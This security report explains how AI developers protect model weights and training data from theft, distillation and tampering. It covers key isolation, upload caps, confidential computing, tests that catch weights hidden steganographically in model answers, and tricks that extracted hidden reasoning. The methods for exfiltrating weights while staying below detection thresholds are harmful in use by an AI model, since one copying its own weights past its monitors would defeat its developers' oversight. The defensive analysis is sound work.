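Neither kind of encryption stops a person with valid credentials. When an engineer at the claims company opens the weights, her laptop sends her login to the storage service, which checks that her account may read the file, obtains the key and returns a readable copy. A thief who has stolen her login, or who took over her laptop after she logged in, can get a readable copy the same way. The thief doesn't have to break the encryption, so a stronger cipher or a longer key makes no difference. Stronger encryption would not have stopped Linwei Ding either, because Google had given him access to the documents he uploaded.

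The use of stolen credentials can also go unnoticed for a long time. In 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip in April. Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data, but the case shows that access controls do little to stop someone who holds a working key.

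### Isolating keys and taking copies offline

Stolen files stay unreadable for longer if the key needed to decrypt them is kept elsewhere. In a common arrangement, the company encrypts each file with its own data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves a separate, hardened device. A program that needs the file sends the encrypted data key to the device, which decrypts and returns it if the program has permission. An intruder who copies the entire storage account gets only encrypted files and encrypted keys.

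The device also lets the company monitor all requests for keys in one place. If the claims company loads its weights onto new servers twice a week, a third request in the same week is worth a phone call to check. If an account looks suspicious, the company can cut it off from every file at once by refusing its requests for keys.

An intruder can defeat key isolation by taking over a program that has permission to use the device holding the master key. The device decrypts whatever that program sends it, so the intruder can get data decrypted without ever seeing the key. Isolation fails completely if the same administrator account controls both the storage and the keys, which can easily happen by accident when one cloud provider sells both.

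Offline storage means keeping a copy on equipment with no network connection. It suits data the organisation has to keep but rarely uses, such as the claims company's closed cases or last year's weights. The university in Sherman's example could hold its original health records offline and give researchers a copy with only the fields they need. To reach the offline data, a remote thief has to persuade someone to connect the disk or wait until someone connects it for a legitimate reason.

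Offline copies are vulnerable to anyone with physical access. A disk in a cupboard has no log of who read it, and a cleaner can carry it out in a bag, so the offline copy needs encryption too, with the key stored elsewhere. The copy used to serve customers can't be kept offline, and it is usually the one a thief would most like to have.

### Limiting who can open the file

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. The claims company has already found that 41 people can download its weights but only nine need to. It should also ask what work each of those nine does. An engineer who tests the model can send it claims and read its answers without a copy of the weights. An engineer who moves the model to new servers does need to copy the file, but perhaps for only an hour a month.

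Protecting stored data is harder for AI developers than for most software companies. Ordinary programmers can test an application with invented customer records and keep the real data in the live system. OWASP points out that a model has to learn from real data, so the sensitive records are in the development environment, where people expect to experiment freely. It recommends splitting that environment into separate areas, with one for engineers who collect and clean data and another for engineers who train models. Under this arrangement, application developers may be able to read training data but not change it.

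Access permissions tend to build up again after they are cut back, for example when someone gets temporary access to fix an urgent problem and nobody removes it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists further work to follow a May 2025 security upgrade, starting with resolving exceptions and bypasses to the company's controls. A control with many exceptions may protect very little, and the exceptions often belong to senior people with the widest access.

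The same upgrade, known as ASL-3, included two-person approval for access to weights. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, so one stolen account is no longer enough to reach the weights. The permission expires automatically, which means few people have access at any moment and the security team has less activity to watch.

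Collusion aside, approval probably fails most often because approvers get bored. An approver who sees thirty requests a day and has never refused one will stop reading the reasons. Approvers read requests more carefully when they are rare, so the company should first remove the need for routine access and then require approval for what remains.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections cover "basic" insiders, meaning those without access to systems that process the weights. They exclude anyone who has standing access to those systems or can request it, as well as state programmes that target the company specifically. Two-person approval would still hinder a disloyal engineer, but a planner who depends on a developer with ASL-3 protections can't assume the developer has dealt with the threat of a departing engineer who has access to the weights.

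An approved export can also hide stolen data. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (2025) describes how someone with access to a store of medical images can compress some of them and hide them in a trained model. A hospital that forbids researchers to take images home but lets them export finished models might never notice the theft. Whoever reviews an export needs to consider what the file could contain and whether it is larger than it should be.

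### Removing people from the data

If a thief wants to expose people, deleting their data protects them better than any security control. The claims company might need ten years of payments to train its model but only three years of bank account numbers to handle disputes. It can delete the other seven years of account numbers without making the model any worse. It also has to delete them from the backups, the labelling supplier's copy and the folder an engineer made for a test in 2023, and having already mapped the attack paths helps it find these copies.

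De-identification means removing or altering the details that connect a record to a person. The simplest version replaces each name with a random code and stores the list that matches codes to names separately. A thief who gets both the records and the list can undo this immediately, so the list needs the same isolation as an encryption key.

Even without the list, a combination of ordinary facts can identify someone, such as a 58-year-old bus driver who broke a hip in March in a town of 900 people. The company can make such records safer by replacing exact ages with ranges and towns with regions, but each change removes something the model might have learned from. Free text is harder to de-identify, because doctors and claimants mention names, employers and relatives in places where software can miss them. De-identification also does little to stop a thief who wants to train a rival model,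 since the records are still useful for that.

Some organisations avoid collecting the records in one place. In federated learning, several hospitals each train a copy of a model on their own patients and send only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. According to OWASP, this lowers the risk that all the data leaks but raises the risk that some of it does, because there are more sites to attack. A dishonest operator of the central server can also reconstruct some patients' data from the changes it receives. Whether to use federated learning depends partly on who the likely thief is. It would make theft harder for someone who wants bulk data, but someone looking for one patient might just try the least secure hospital.

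### Decoys and marks

A decoy, or honeypot, is a file or system that exists only to catch intruders. The start-up could put a file called "final weights backup" in a folder that no program uses. No one has a good reason to open it, so any attempt is worth investigating. This makes decoys unusually easy to monitor, whereas an alarm on the real weights would go off whenever an engineer used them. Anthropic lists honeypots among its ASL-3 measures.

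Decoys fail against thieves who know which file is real, including most insiders and any intruder patient enough to watch where the training programs get their weights. Backup software and virus scanners open every file they find, so the start-up has to exempt them from the alarm. An intruder who takes over the backup software can then read the decoy without setting it off.

Decoys can also go inside a dataset. The claims company could add a few invented claimants with working email addresses that it uses nowhere else, and put different ones in the copy it sends to the labelling supplier. If a message arrives at an address that appears only in the supplier's copy, the company knows that the data has leaked and roughly where from. The company has to exclude the invented claims from training or keep their number too small to matter.

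The nearest equivalent for weights is a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the numbers that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested it alongside two other defences, which make the weights harder to compress or harder to find. They consider the watermark the most attractive of the three because it is effective and cheap. Watermarks and decoy records only reveal a theft after the event. A rival company that plans to sell a product built on the stolen model would worry about them because it might have to answer for the theft in court, but a foreign intelligence service that runs the model in its own building has much less to fear.

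### Protecting data while a machine uses it

An administrator with full control of an ordinary server can copy a model's decrypted weights from memory while the model is running. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts data whenever it writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

This would be of little use if the administrator could make the chip run a program that prints the weights, so the chip produces a signed statement of exactly which program it has loaded (attestation). The key device checks the signature and releases the key to the weights only if the program is on an approved list. The two protections depend on each other, since an isolated key device relies on attestation to distinguish an approved program from an intruder's.

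OWASP suggests using confidential computing to hide training data and model parameters even from the engineers who build the model. For the start-up, the main benefit is hiding them from the cloud provider's administrators, whose access is one of the routes on its map that it can't close itself.

An attacker can defeat confidential computing in several ways. If the approved program has a flaw that leaks data, the chip will not stop the leak. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge the statement and receive the weights on a machine with no protection. The chip makers' threat models also exclude physical attacks, as Thiergart and colleagues note, so the start-up should ask which of the provider's staff can physically access the machine, as well as whether the provider offers confidential computing.

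This encryption also takes time, particularly when large amounts of data move between chips. The delay depends on the model and how customers use it, so a company should measure the slowdown on its own work before buying special hardware.

### How long it takes to carry a model out

Model weights are larger than most secrets, which helps protect them. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed capping the total data that can leave the servers, so that even an intruder with complete control of them would have to wait. The proposal is attractive because a cap is simple to enforce and doesn't depend on recognising the intruder.

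The arithmetic is just as simple:

time = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Sending it out at 10 megabits a second takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. A thief can shorten this by shrinking the file or by using several channels at once.

| Form of the weights | One channel at 10 megabits a second | Ten such channels |
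|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 8 bits per weight | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 32 hours | 3.2 hours |

The right-hand column shows why the cap has to apply to the total amount of data leaving all servers. Limiting each server separately does little if an intruder controls a hundred of them.

The bottom row comes from an experiment by Brown and colleagues. Companies usually need compressed models to run fast, which limits how much they can compress them. A thief can accept a damaged model and repair it after the theft. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per weight, then restored it by training it on a billion more tokens (words or parts of words), about 0.01% as many as its original training used. Its score on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. A model given the same extra training from random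 weights did no better than chance, so the recovery depended on the compressed weights.

The reported 16-fold compression is closer to 14-fold, since it uses 1.15 bits per weight instead of the usual 16. A much larger model, Llama-3-70B, might shrink 160-fold, but the evidence is weaker. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not on a test of the restored model. Still, a planner shouldn't treat the size of the file on disk as the amount a thief has to move, because "nearly all the weights" can mean a rough version of every weight.

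Brown and colleagues also consider a thief who opens many customer accounts and hides a little of the weight data in each answer the model gives them. The time in days is the compressed size in bits divided by the product of three numbers: the bits each account receives per day, the number of accounts and the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. In their text-only case, each account receives ten pages a day, or about 240,000 bits. If the thief has 100,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the bits, extracting the one-trillion-weight model takes about nine years at one byte per weight and 16 months at 1.15 bits per weight.

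Time matters because each day gives the defender another chance to notice the theft. If the chance of detection is p per day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p) raised to the number of days. At half a percent a day, the nine-year theft has practically no chance of success, and the 16-month theft has about a 9% chance. Text is the slowest case. Half an hour of speech at 32,000 bits a second is 240 times as much data as ten pages of text, so the same accounts could finish the 16-month theft in about two days if speech hides data equally well.

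The fixed chance of detection is the least realistic part of this model. A thief who sends more each day is presumably easier to spot, so the fastest attack isn't always the best. But the model does explain why compression helps a thief so much. Compression shortens the theft without making any single day more suspicious.

The start-up's model is too small for a limit on outbound traffic to protect it. If the model takes up 100 megabytes, a thief can copy it over a 10-megabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. A million short records with names and bank account numbers might take up a gigabyte, which would take about 13 minutes. Outbound limits protect large files that are worthless unless complete, and very few datasets are like that.

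### Outbound limits in practice

Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold its model weights, and unusual traffic can trigger a block. In May 2025, it described these limits as preliminary and more experimental than its other new measures. It hopes eventually to lower the rate until an intruder who has otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic didn't publish the rate. It said that it had already had to learn how data leaves its systems to do this work, and that it might one day have to move weights to networks with no outside connection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, again lists controls against the theft of weights among its ASL-3 protections.

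A company can't set the cap below its legitimate traffic, because customers need their answers, and a large developer's traffic is enormous. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about a terabyte. A cap just large enough for the legitimate traffic would then delay a thief by only one day. These figures are very rough. A reader who commented on the post put both the daily text from one data centre and the size of a model at one to ten terabytes.

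One proposal is to compress a model's answers before they leave the secure servers and expand them outside. A language model can do the compression because it is good at predicting text, and predictable text needs fewer bits. On real chatbot conversations, a model with small additions for different subjects compressed answers to about a tenth of their size. The company could then lower the cap on outgoing data tenfold, and a thief would need ten days to copy out the weights instead of one.

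However, a thief can also compress the weights. If the terabyte of weights shrinks from 8 bits per weight to 1.15, the ten days fall to about a day and a half. Brown and colleagues have shown this much compression only for a small model, but it would cancel most of the gain.

The post also describes a stranger method, in which a small, public model outside the secure servers drafts an answer and the large model inside answers ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only ten bits then have to leave the servers. In tests, this recovered between 23% and 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier problems, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues don't think the method is ready for customers, who would often get a worse answer than they paid for.

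Another commenter objected that the one-day figure is too pessimistic, and the authors agreed. A thief who used the whole connection would leave every customer without an answer, and someone would notice well before the day ended. A careful thief can mainly use the spare capacity the company keeps for busy periods. If the cap is a terabyte a day and customers use 800 gigabytes, the thief has 200 gigabytes a day and needs five days instead of one. A planner can gain time by trimming the spare capacity, at the risk of slow service when demand jumps.

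### Checking answers for hidden weights

A thief who controls a language model's server can hide stolen data inside the model's real answers instead of replacing them. At many points in a sentence, several words would be reasonable, so the thief can encode the data in which word appears, with one word for 0 and another for 1. A partner who receives the answer can recover the bits, but the text looks normal to everyone else.

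*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed running outgoing text through a small language model and flagging anything the model rates as improbable. This takes little compute and would catch an intruder who sent the weights as raw numbers, but it is much less likely to catch one who encodes them in text using only plausible words.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the model's choice of each token. These choices look random, but they come from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who has the model and the seed can repeat them. The company records each question, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server reruns a random sample and compares the results token by token. A server that hasn't been tampered with should produce almost the same answer.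 Small differences remain because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are, which can change a close choice. The check therefore has to separate these harmless differences from deliberate ones.

In the paper's test on a model with 30 billion weights, an intruder who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the information in the answers, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days. (The abstract gives the false alarm rate as below 1%, and the list of contributions gives it as 0.01%.) The result holds only if the trusted server and the records are secure, the intruder can't predict which answers the company will check, and the weights can't leave by another route, such as a developer's laptop.

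A company also needs to know when to raise the alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, raising it at the first token that the 2025 method from Rinberg and colleagues classes as dangerous. Over 250 answers, the rule raised a false alarm on at least 98% of honest streams. It also missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine results over time, so this is a problem with one way of using their method, not the whole idea.

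The new test combines weak evidence across answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 otherwise, q is the highest plausible share of suspicious answers in honest traffic, and λ sets how strongly each answer counts.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 2. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. Honest traffic leaves the score flat on average, because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If an intruder raises the share of suspicious answers to 40%, the score typically passes the alarm level of 200 after about 19 answers. The real test averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1%, however long it runs. This holds only while customers ask the same kinds of questions and the company runs the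 same software as when it set q.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues evaluated the test on four models. It caught every intruder who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. Intruders who knew the seed did better because they could limit their changes to choices so close that rounding might explain them. The test caught these intruders every time on one model once they sent 0.026 bits per token, but on another it never caught them within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token.

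At 0.03 bits per token, a server that produces a billion tokens a day would take more than 700 years to leak the one-trillion-weight model, stored at one byte per weight. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or about 30 answers as long as those in the tests. Companies should therefore keep keys, passwords and customers' records off the machines that answer questions, even if those machines have strict outbound limits.

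Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote the text compression research and both papers on checking answers. The company is evidently interested in the problem, but that doesn't show that it runs such checks on its own servers.

### What the protections cost researchers

A transfer limit slows staff as much as it slows a thief. A researcher sending a 500-gigabyte dataset to a partner at 10 megabits per second will wait more than four and a half days. The company can make an exception, but it then has to protect that exception, because a thief could use it too.

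Approvals take little time if they are rare. If nine engineers at the claims company each make four requests a day and wait ten minutes for each, the company loses six hours of work a day, not counting the approvers' time. If each engineer makes one request a week, it loses an hour and a half a week. The time lost depends mostly on how much routine work the company can move to tools that never expose the weights.

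In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles. The company also required additional reviews of some changes to sensitive code, and used its model Claude to help with routine ones so that they wouldn't slow engineers down much. It didn't report measurements of how the reviews affected engineers' speed. Checking answers also takes extra computation, since the trusted server has to repeat some of the work. The server can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once, so rerunning it is faster than writing it, typically at three to ten times the speed according to Rinberg and colleagues.

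A less obvious drawback of de-identification and separate storage areas is that they can hide errors. A researcher who can't look at the original claims may not notice that the model fails on handwritten ones, or that a cleaning program has deleted every accent mark. The claims company could let one or two people inspect the originals in a supervised room and report what they find, which is slow but keeps the files where they are.

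People work around rules that make their jobs too hard. An engineer who waits two days for access to a dataset will be tempted to keep a copy on a laptop next time, and the isolated key, second approver and outbound limit won't protect that copy. Before each new rule takes effect, the planner should ask the engineers what they would do under it, then look for forgotten copies a month after it starts.

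## Protecting a model from being copied or mined through its interface

A company that sells access to a model has to let strangers use it. The company's servers decrypt the weights to answer each question, so an attacker who only needs answers can sign up as a customer instead of stealing the stored files.

An attacker working through a model's interface might want to copy the model's abilities, work out some of its weights or architecture, or get it to repeat private records from its training data. The campaigns that AI developers disclosed in 2026 were attempts to copy abilities.

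### Copying abilities

To distill a model, a rival writes prompts on the tasks it cares about and trains its own model (the student) on the answers. A narrow model is probably the easiest to copy. A competitor could send the start-up's image recognition model 200,000 photographs and keep the labels it returns instead of paying people to write them.

A rival distilling a general model has to choose which skills to copy. According to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. It can put selected skills into a smaller model that costs less to run, but the smaller model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards.

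The most valuable material is often the model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before its final answer. For a maths problem, the reasoning shows how to reach an answer that may be just a single number. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from customers, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes it as a prime target.

To test how much the reasoning adds, OpenAI trained two versions of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One was trained with the exact reasoning, and the other with only the summaries that customers see. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the version trained with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only at the highest amount of computing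 power tested, and the version trained with summaries did better at lower amounts. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less rewarding, but a rival can still learn a lot from ordinary answers.

### Recovering weights from answers

If the claims company's model multiplied each of 20 facts about a claim by a weight and added the results to a constant, each query would give a rival one equation. The rival could then solve for all 20 weights and the constant with 21 well-chosen queries.

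A language model is too complicated to solve this way, but its last step is simple. The model reduces the text so far to a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers, and its final layer turns these into a score for each of about 100,000 tokens that could come next. Every list of 100,000 scores is therefore a combination of the same 4,000 lists. An attacker who collects enough full lists will find that each new one is a combination of earlier ones, which reveals the width of the layer. The lists also reveal the final layer's weights, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

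This layer would have 400 million weights, or 5% of a model with eight billion. The attacker learns almost nothing about the other 95% and can't run the model, so the layer is mainly useful for studying the model's design.

A provider can make a model much harder to copy or mine by returning only text, or the scores of only a few likely tokens. Rounding the scores helps too. But if the API also lets customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, an attacker may be able to rebuild the missing scores, so it's risky to offer that feature alongside scores. Removing scores also hurts honest developers, who use them to judge how sure the model is and to decide which cases need a person.

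### Extracting training records

Models can memorise parts of their training data, especially text that appears many times. An attacker can type the start of a record and see whether the model completes it. They can also compare the model's confidence in a real record with its confidence in a slightly altered one. This comparison can show only that the record was probably in the training data, but that is still damaging if everyone in the dataset claimed for psychiatric treatment, because it suggests that the person in the record did too.

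Neither method yields the whole dataset. The attacker also can't easily tell a memorised bank account number from one the model made up. An extortion gang that wants thousands of genuine files would do better to steal them directly.

The surest protection is to remove private details before training, and deleting duplicate records also helps. If the company has to keep some private details, it can use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one person's record. In its strictest form, including or omitting a record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the company chooses ε. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1, but about 22,000 when ε is 10, which guarantees almost nothing.

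A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Accuracy usually drops most for rare cases, because the model has few examples of them, so protecting claimants' privacy might make the claims company's model less accurate for customers with unusual claims.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). Google reported a campaign that sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. By September, Google was describing campaigns of over 100 million prompts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*.

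Anthropic has given more detail about who was responsible. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It accused more in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The table also includes figures from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

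| Disclosure | Company named | Volume | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Included above |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Included above |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | Over 3,500 |
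| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | Almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days | 5,380 |
| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot AI, for the core of the activity | 16,000 attempts to extract reasoning, at the peak on July 24 and 25 | Over 4,000 |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests.

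The proxies also exposed other people's data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations through Claude, some containing sensitive information, and kept Claude's answers for training. An organisation that buys a cheap model should ask the supplier whether it forwards queries to anyone else.

Anthropic based its February accusations on IP addresses, details attached to each request, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Moonshot denied in July building its Kimi K3 model through distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* (2026).

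In the register, all of this counts as disclosure by the victim. The providers can count queries reliably, but they know less about what a rival did with the answers. Anthropic also has a motive to stress the campaigns' importance, because it cites them as a reason for US limits on chip exports.

The US government has since backed the accusations. The National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), adding StepFun and Z.AI to the four in the table. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

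Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies list the models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain this, but the agencies don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. A planner can accept that the campaigns took place and still doubt the agencies' account of which models were used to train which.

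The Reuters review is useful because its evidence doesn't come from the American providers. It found Chinese researchers using US models to write answers and code, and Chinese companies building software to automate the process. This supports the claim that distillation is common in China, but not the specific claims about fake accounts.

### Is it theft?

Google calls these campaigns intellectual property theft. According to Reuters, Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique, and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions over covert campaigns that amount to theft.

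Distillation isn't illegal, and developers often use it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the Allen Institute for AI used it to develop its open model Olmo 3, and that OpenAI sells tools for it. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its models' answers to build competing models, so a rival that does this may be breaking a contract without committing a crime.

The Decoder reported the complaints about data theft with open irony. AI developers trained their own models on enormous amounts of web text, mostly without asking the people who wrote it, so they can't easily argue that learning from someone else's published words is always theft. Their complaint is much stronger when a rival uses fake accounts or stolen passwords. They can also argue that a student model could help with cyberattacks that the original would refuse to assist, which is a safety concern regardless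 of who owns the answers.

It's also unclear how much the rivals gained. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, uses a range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, the February figures for Moonshot and MiniMax come to 160 to 410 billion tokens combined, and DeepSeek's to less than 4 billion. Leading models learn from trillions of tokens, though a good answer to a hard problem is far more useful than the same amount of ordinary web text.

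### Identity checks and query limits

In September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations under majority Chinese control, wherever they operate, according to Mediafax's *Compania Anthropic blochează accesul firmelor chineze la inteligența artificială*. The campaign it attributes to Alibaba began about eight months later, so the rule alone didn't keep determined rivals out. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, because fraudsters used these most often. Honest students, researchers and small companies will therefore tend to wait longest for approval. Even a perfect check fails if the attacker has a real customer's password, and Google has seen campaigns rotate queries through thousands of stolen credentials and fake accounts.

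A limit on queries per account works against only some campaigns. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly three million queries a day, or about 860 per account if spread evenly over 3,500 accounts. A limit of 100 a day would have cut the total by almost 90% until the operators opened more accounts. But Moonshot's 300,000 requests over ten days come to fewer than six per account per day, which looks like ordinary use, so no limit that customers would accept could catch them. A limit of 100 would also stop an honest insurer from sending 2,000 claims a day.

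### Looking for accounts that work together

Traffic from many accounts can look suspicious when viewed together, even when each account looks normal on its own. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts because they shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Other signs are thousands of variations on one prompt and requests concentrated on skills that are useful for training. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

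This kind of detection can be fast. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says it now often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. These numbers also show how easily distillers replace lost accounts.

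Filters that check individual requests sometimes block honest ones. Anthropic says its filter has a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That could still mean up to 1,000 refusals for every million honest requests. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, and honest customers may have to pay too, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

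### Returning less information

Encryption hasn't always kept a model's reasoning hidden. Providers often send the reasoning to the customer as an encrypted block, which the customer returns with the next question so that the provider doesn't have to store it. Distillers put a block from one conversation into another and asked the model to write out what it contained. The provider's system decrypted the block, so they didn't have to break the encryption. In July, independent researchers used much the same method to get weaker models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reveal the reasoning of stronger ones, according to Tom's Hardware. These attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them.

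OpenAI now ties each block to the conversation that produced it and discards the block if someone edits an earlier message, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts are independent, an attacker who used to need about two tries now needs about 500, and each try gives OpenAI another chance to notice the attack. The success rate for recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

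Anthropic measured real campaigns instead of test attacks. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives an early estimate that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Both companies evaluated their own defenses, and according to Clubic, Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long the improvement will last. The estimate also seems to refer mainly to reasoning, so it doesn't show that distillers collect fewer ordinary answers.

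Some distillers may have switched providers. IBTimes UK repeats a report that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's models after Anthropic tightened its defences. The report relies on anonymous sources, and none of the three companies had confirmed it. But a rival can choose among several good models, so each provider's protection depends partly on the others' defences. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they share signs of attack with other developers.

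The new restrictions also affect honest developers whose software edits earlier messages, perhaps to shorten a long conversation. Anthropic's system can drop the affected reasoning blocks so the software keeps working, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap.

### Altered answers and watermarks

The three US agencies advise providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the stolen answers make poor training material. Google says it has successfully deployed methods that reduce the usefulness of what attackers collect. The agencies also report that distillers check the quality of answers to detect this. An honest customer under suspicion would be worse off with an altered answer than with a refusal, because they might not know the answer was bad. That risk seems too high for a model that helps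 assess medical claims.

A watermark can help a provider detect copying while leaving the quality of answers mostly intact. The provider secretly marks half of all tokens as favoured, often changes which half, and makes the model choose favoured tokens slightly more than half the time. Another model trained on the answers may learn a weaker form of this bias. If it chooses favoured tokens 51% of the time, a sample of 90,000 tokens would contain about 45,900 favoured ones instead of 45,000. Chance would typically move the count by only about 150, so the difference would be strong evidence of copying.

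A rival can weaken the watermark by rewriting the answers before training on them. The provider also needs access to the finished student model to check for the watermark, and by then the copying is over. Anthropic's attributions in February relied on account and network records, not a watermark.

### What the claims company can do

The claims company is in a better position than the big providers because it knows all its customers. Its register already notes an account that sends ten times as many queries as any other. The company can ask the insurer that holds the account how many claims it handles and compare that with the logs. If the insurer handles 2,000 claims a month and the account sends 40,000 queries, the company should find out where the other 38,000 come from. Real claims also tend to cluster around common injuries and amounts, while a rival exploring the model might try every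 combination.

The company could also return "pay", "refuse" or "refer to a person" instead of an exact score. A rival would then learn less from each query, while most insurers would lose very little useful information. If some insurers need the score to check the model's fairness, the company can provide it under a contract that bans using it to train another model, and limit their monthly queries to slightly more than the number of claims they handle.

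## Protecting data and models from tampering and destruction

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, an outsider can influence the model by tampering with its training data. Encryption, access rules and hashes protect data only after it is collected, so they can't help if a saboteur posted false claim reports on a public forum before a claims company copied the forum's pages.

Sherman thinks this gap matters most when the attacker is well funded and persistent, like the Chinese government, because it could put a lot of work into poisoning a particular dataset. That is probably right for private datasets, but experiments since 2023 suggest that an attacker can poison public ones with very little money and surprisingly little data.

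### Four aims

People who tamper with training data may want to make the model worse overall, plant a backdoor, or change what the model says about one subject. People who destroy or lock data usually want a ransom, though a rival or a hostile state might instead want to stop the work.

| Aim | Example at the claims company | Would ordinary tests reveal it? | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade the model | Someone at the labelling supplier marks valid claims as fraudulent at random | Usually, because accuracy falls | Spot checks of labels, a private test set, an earlier version to return to |
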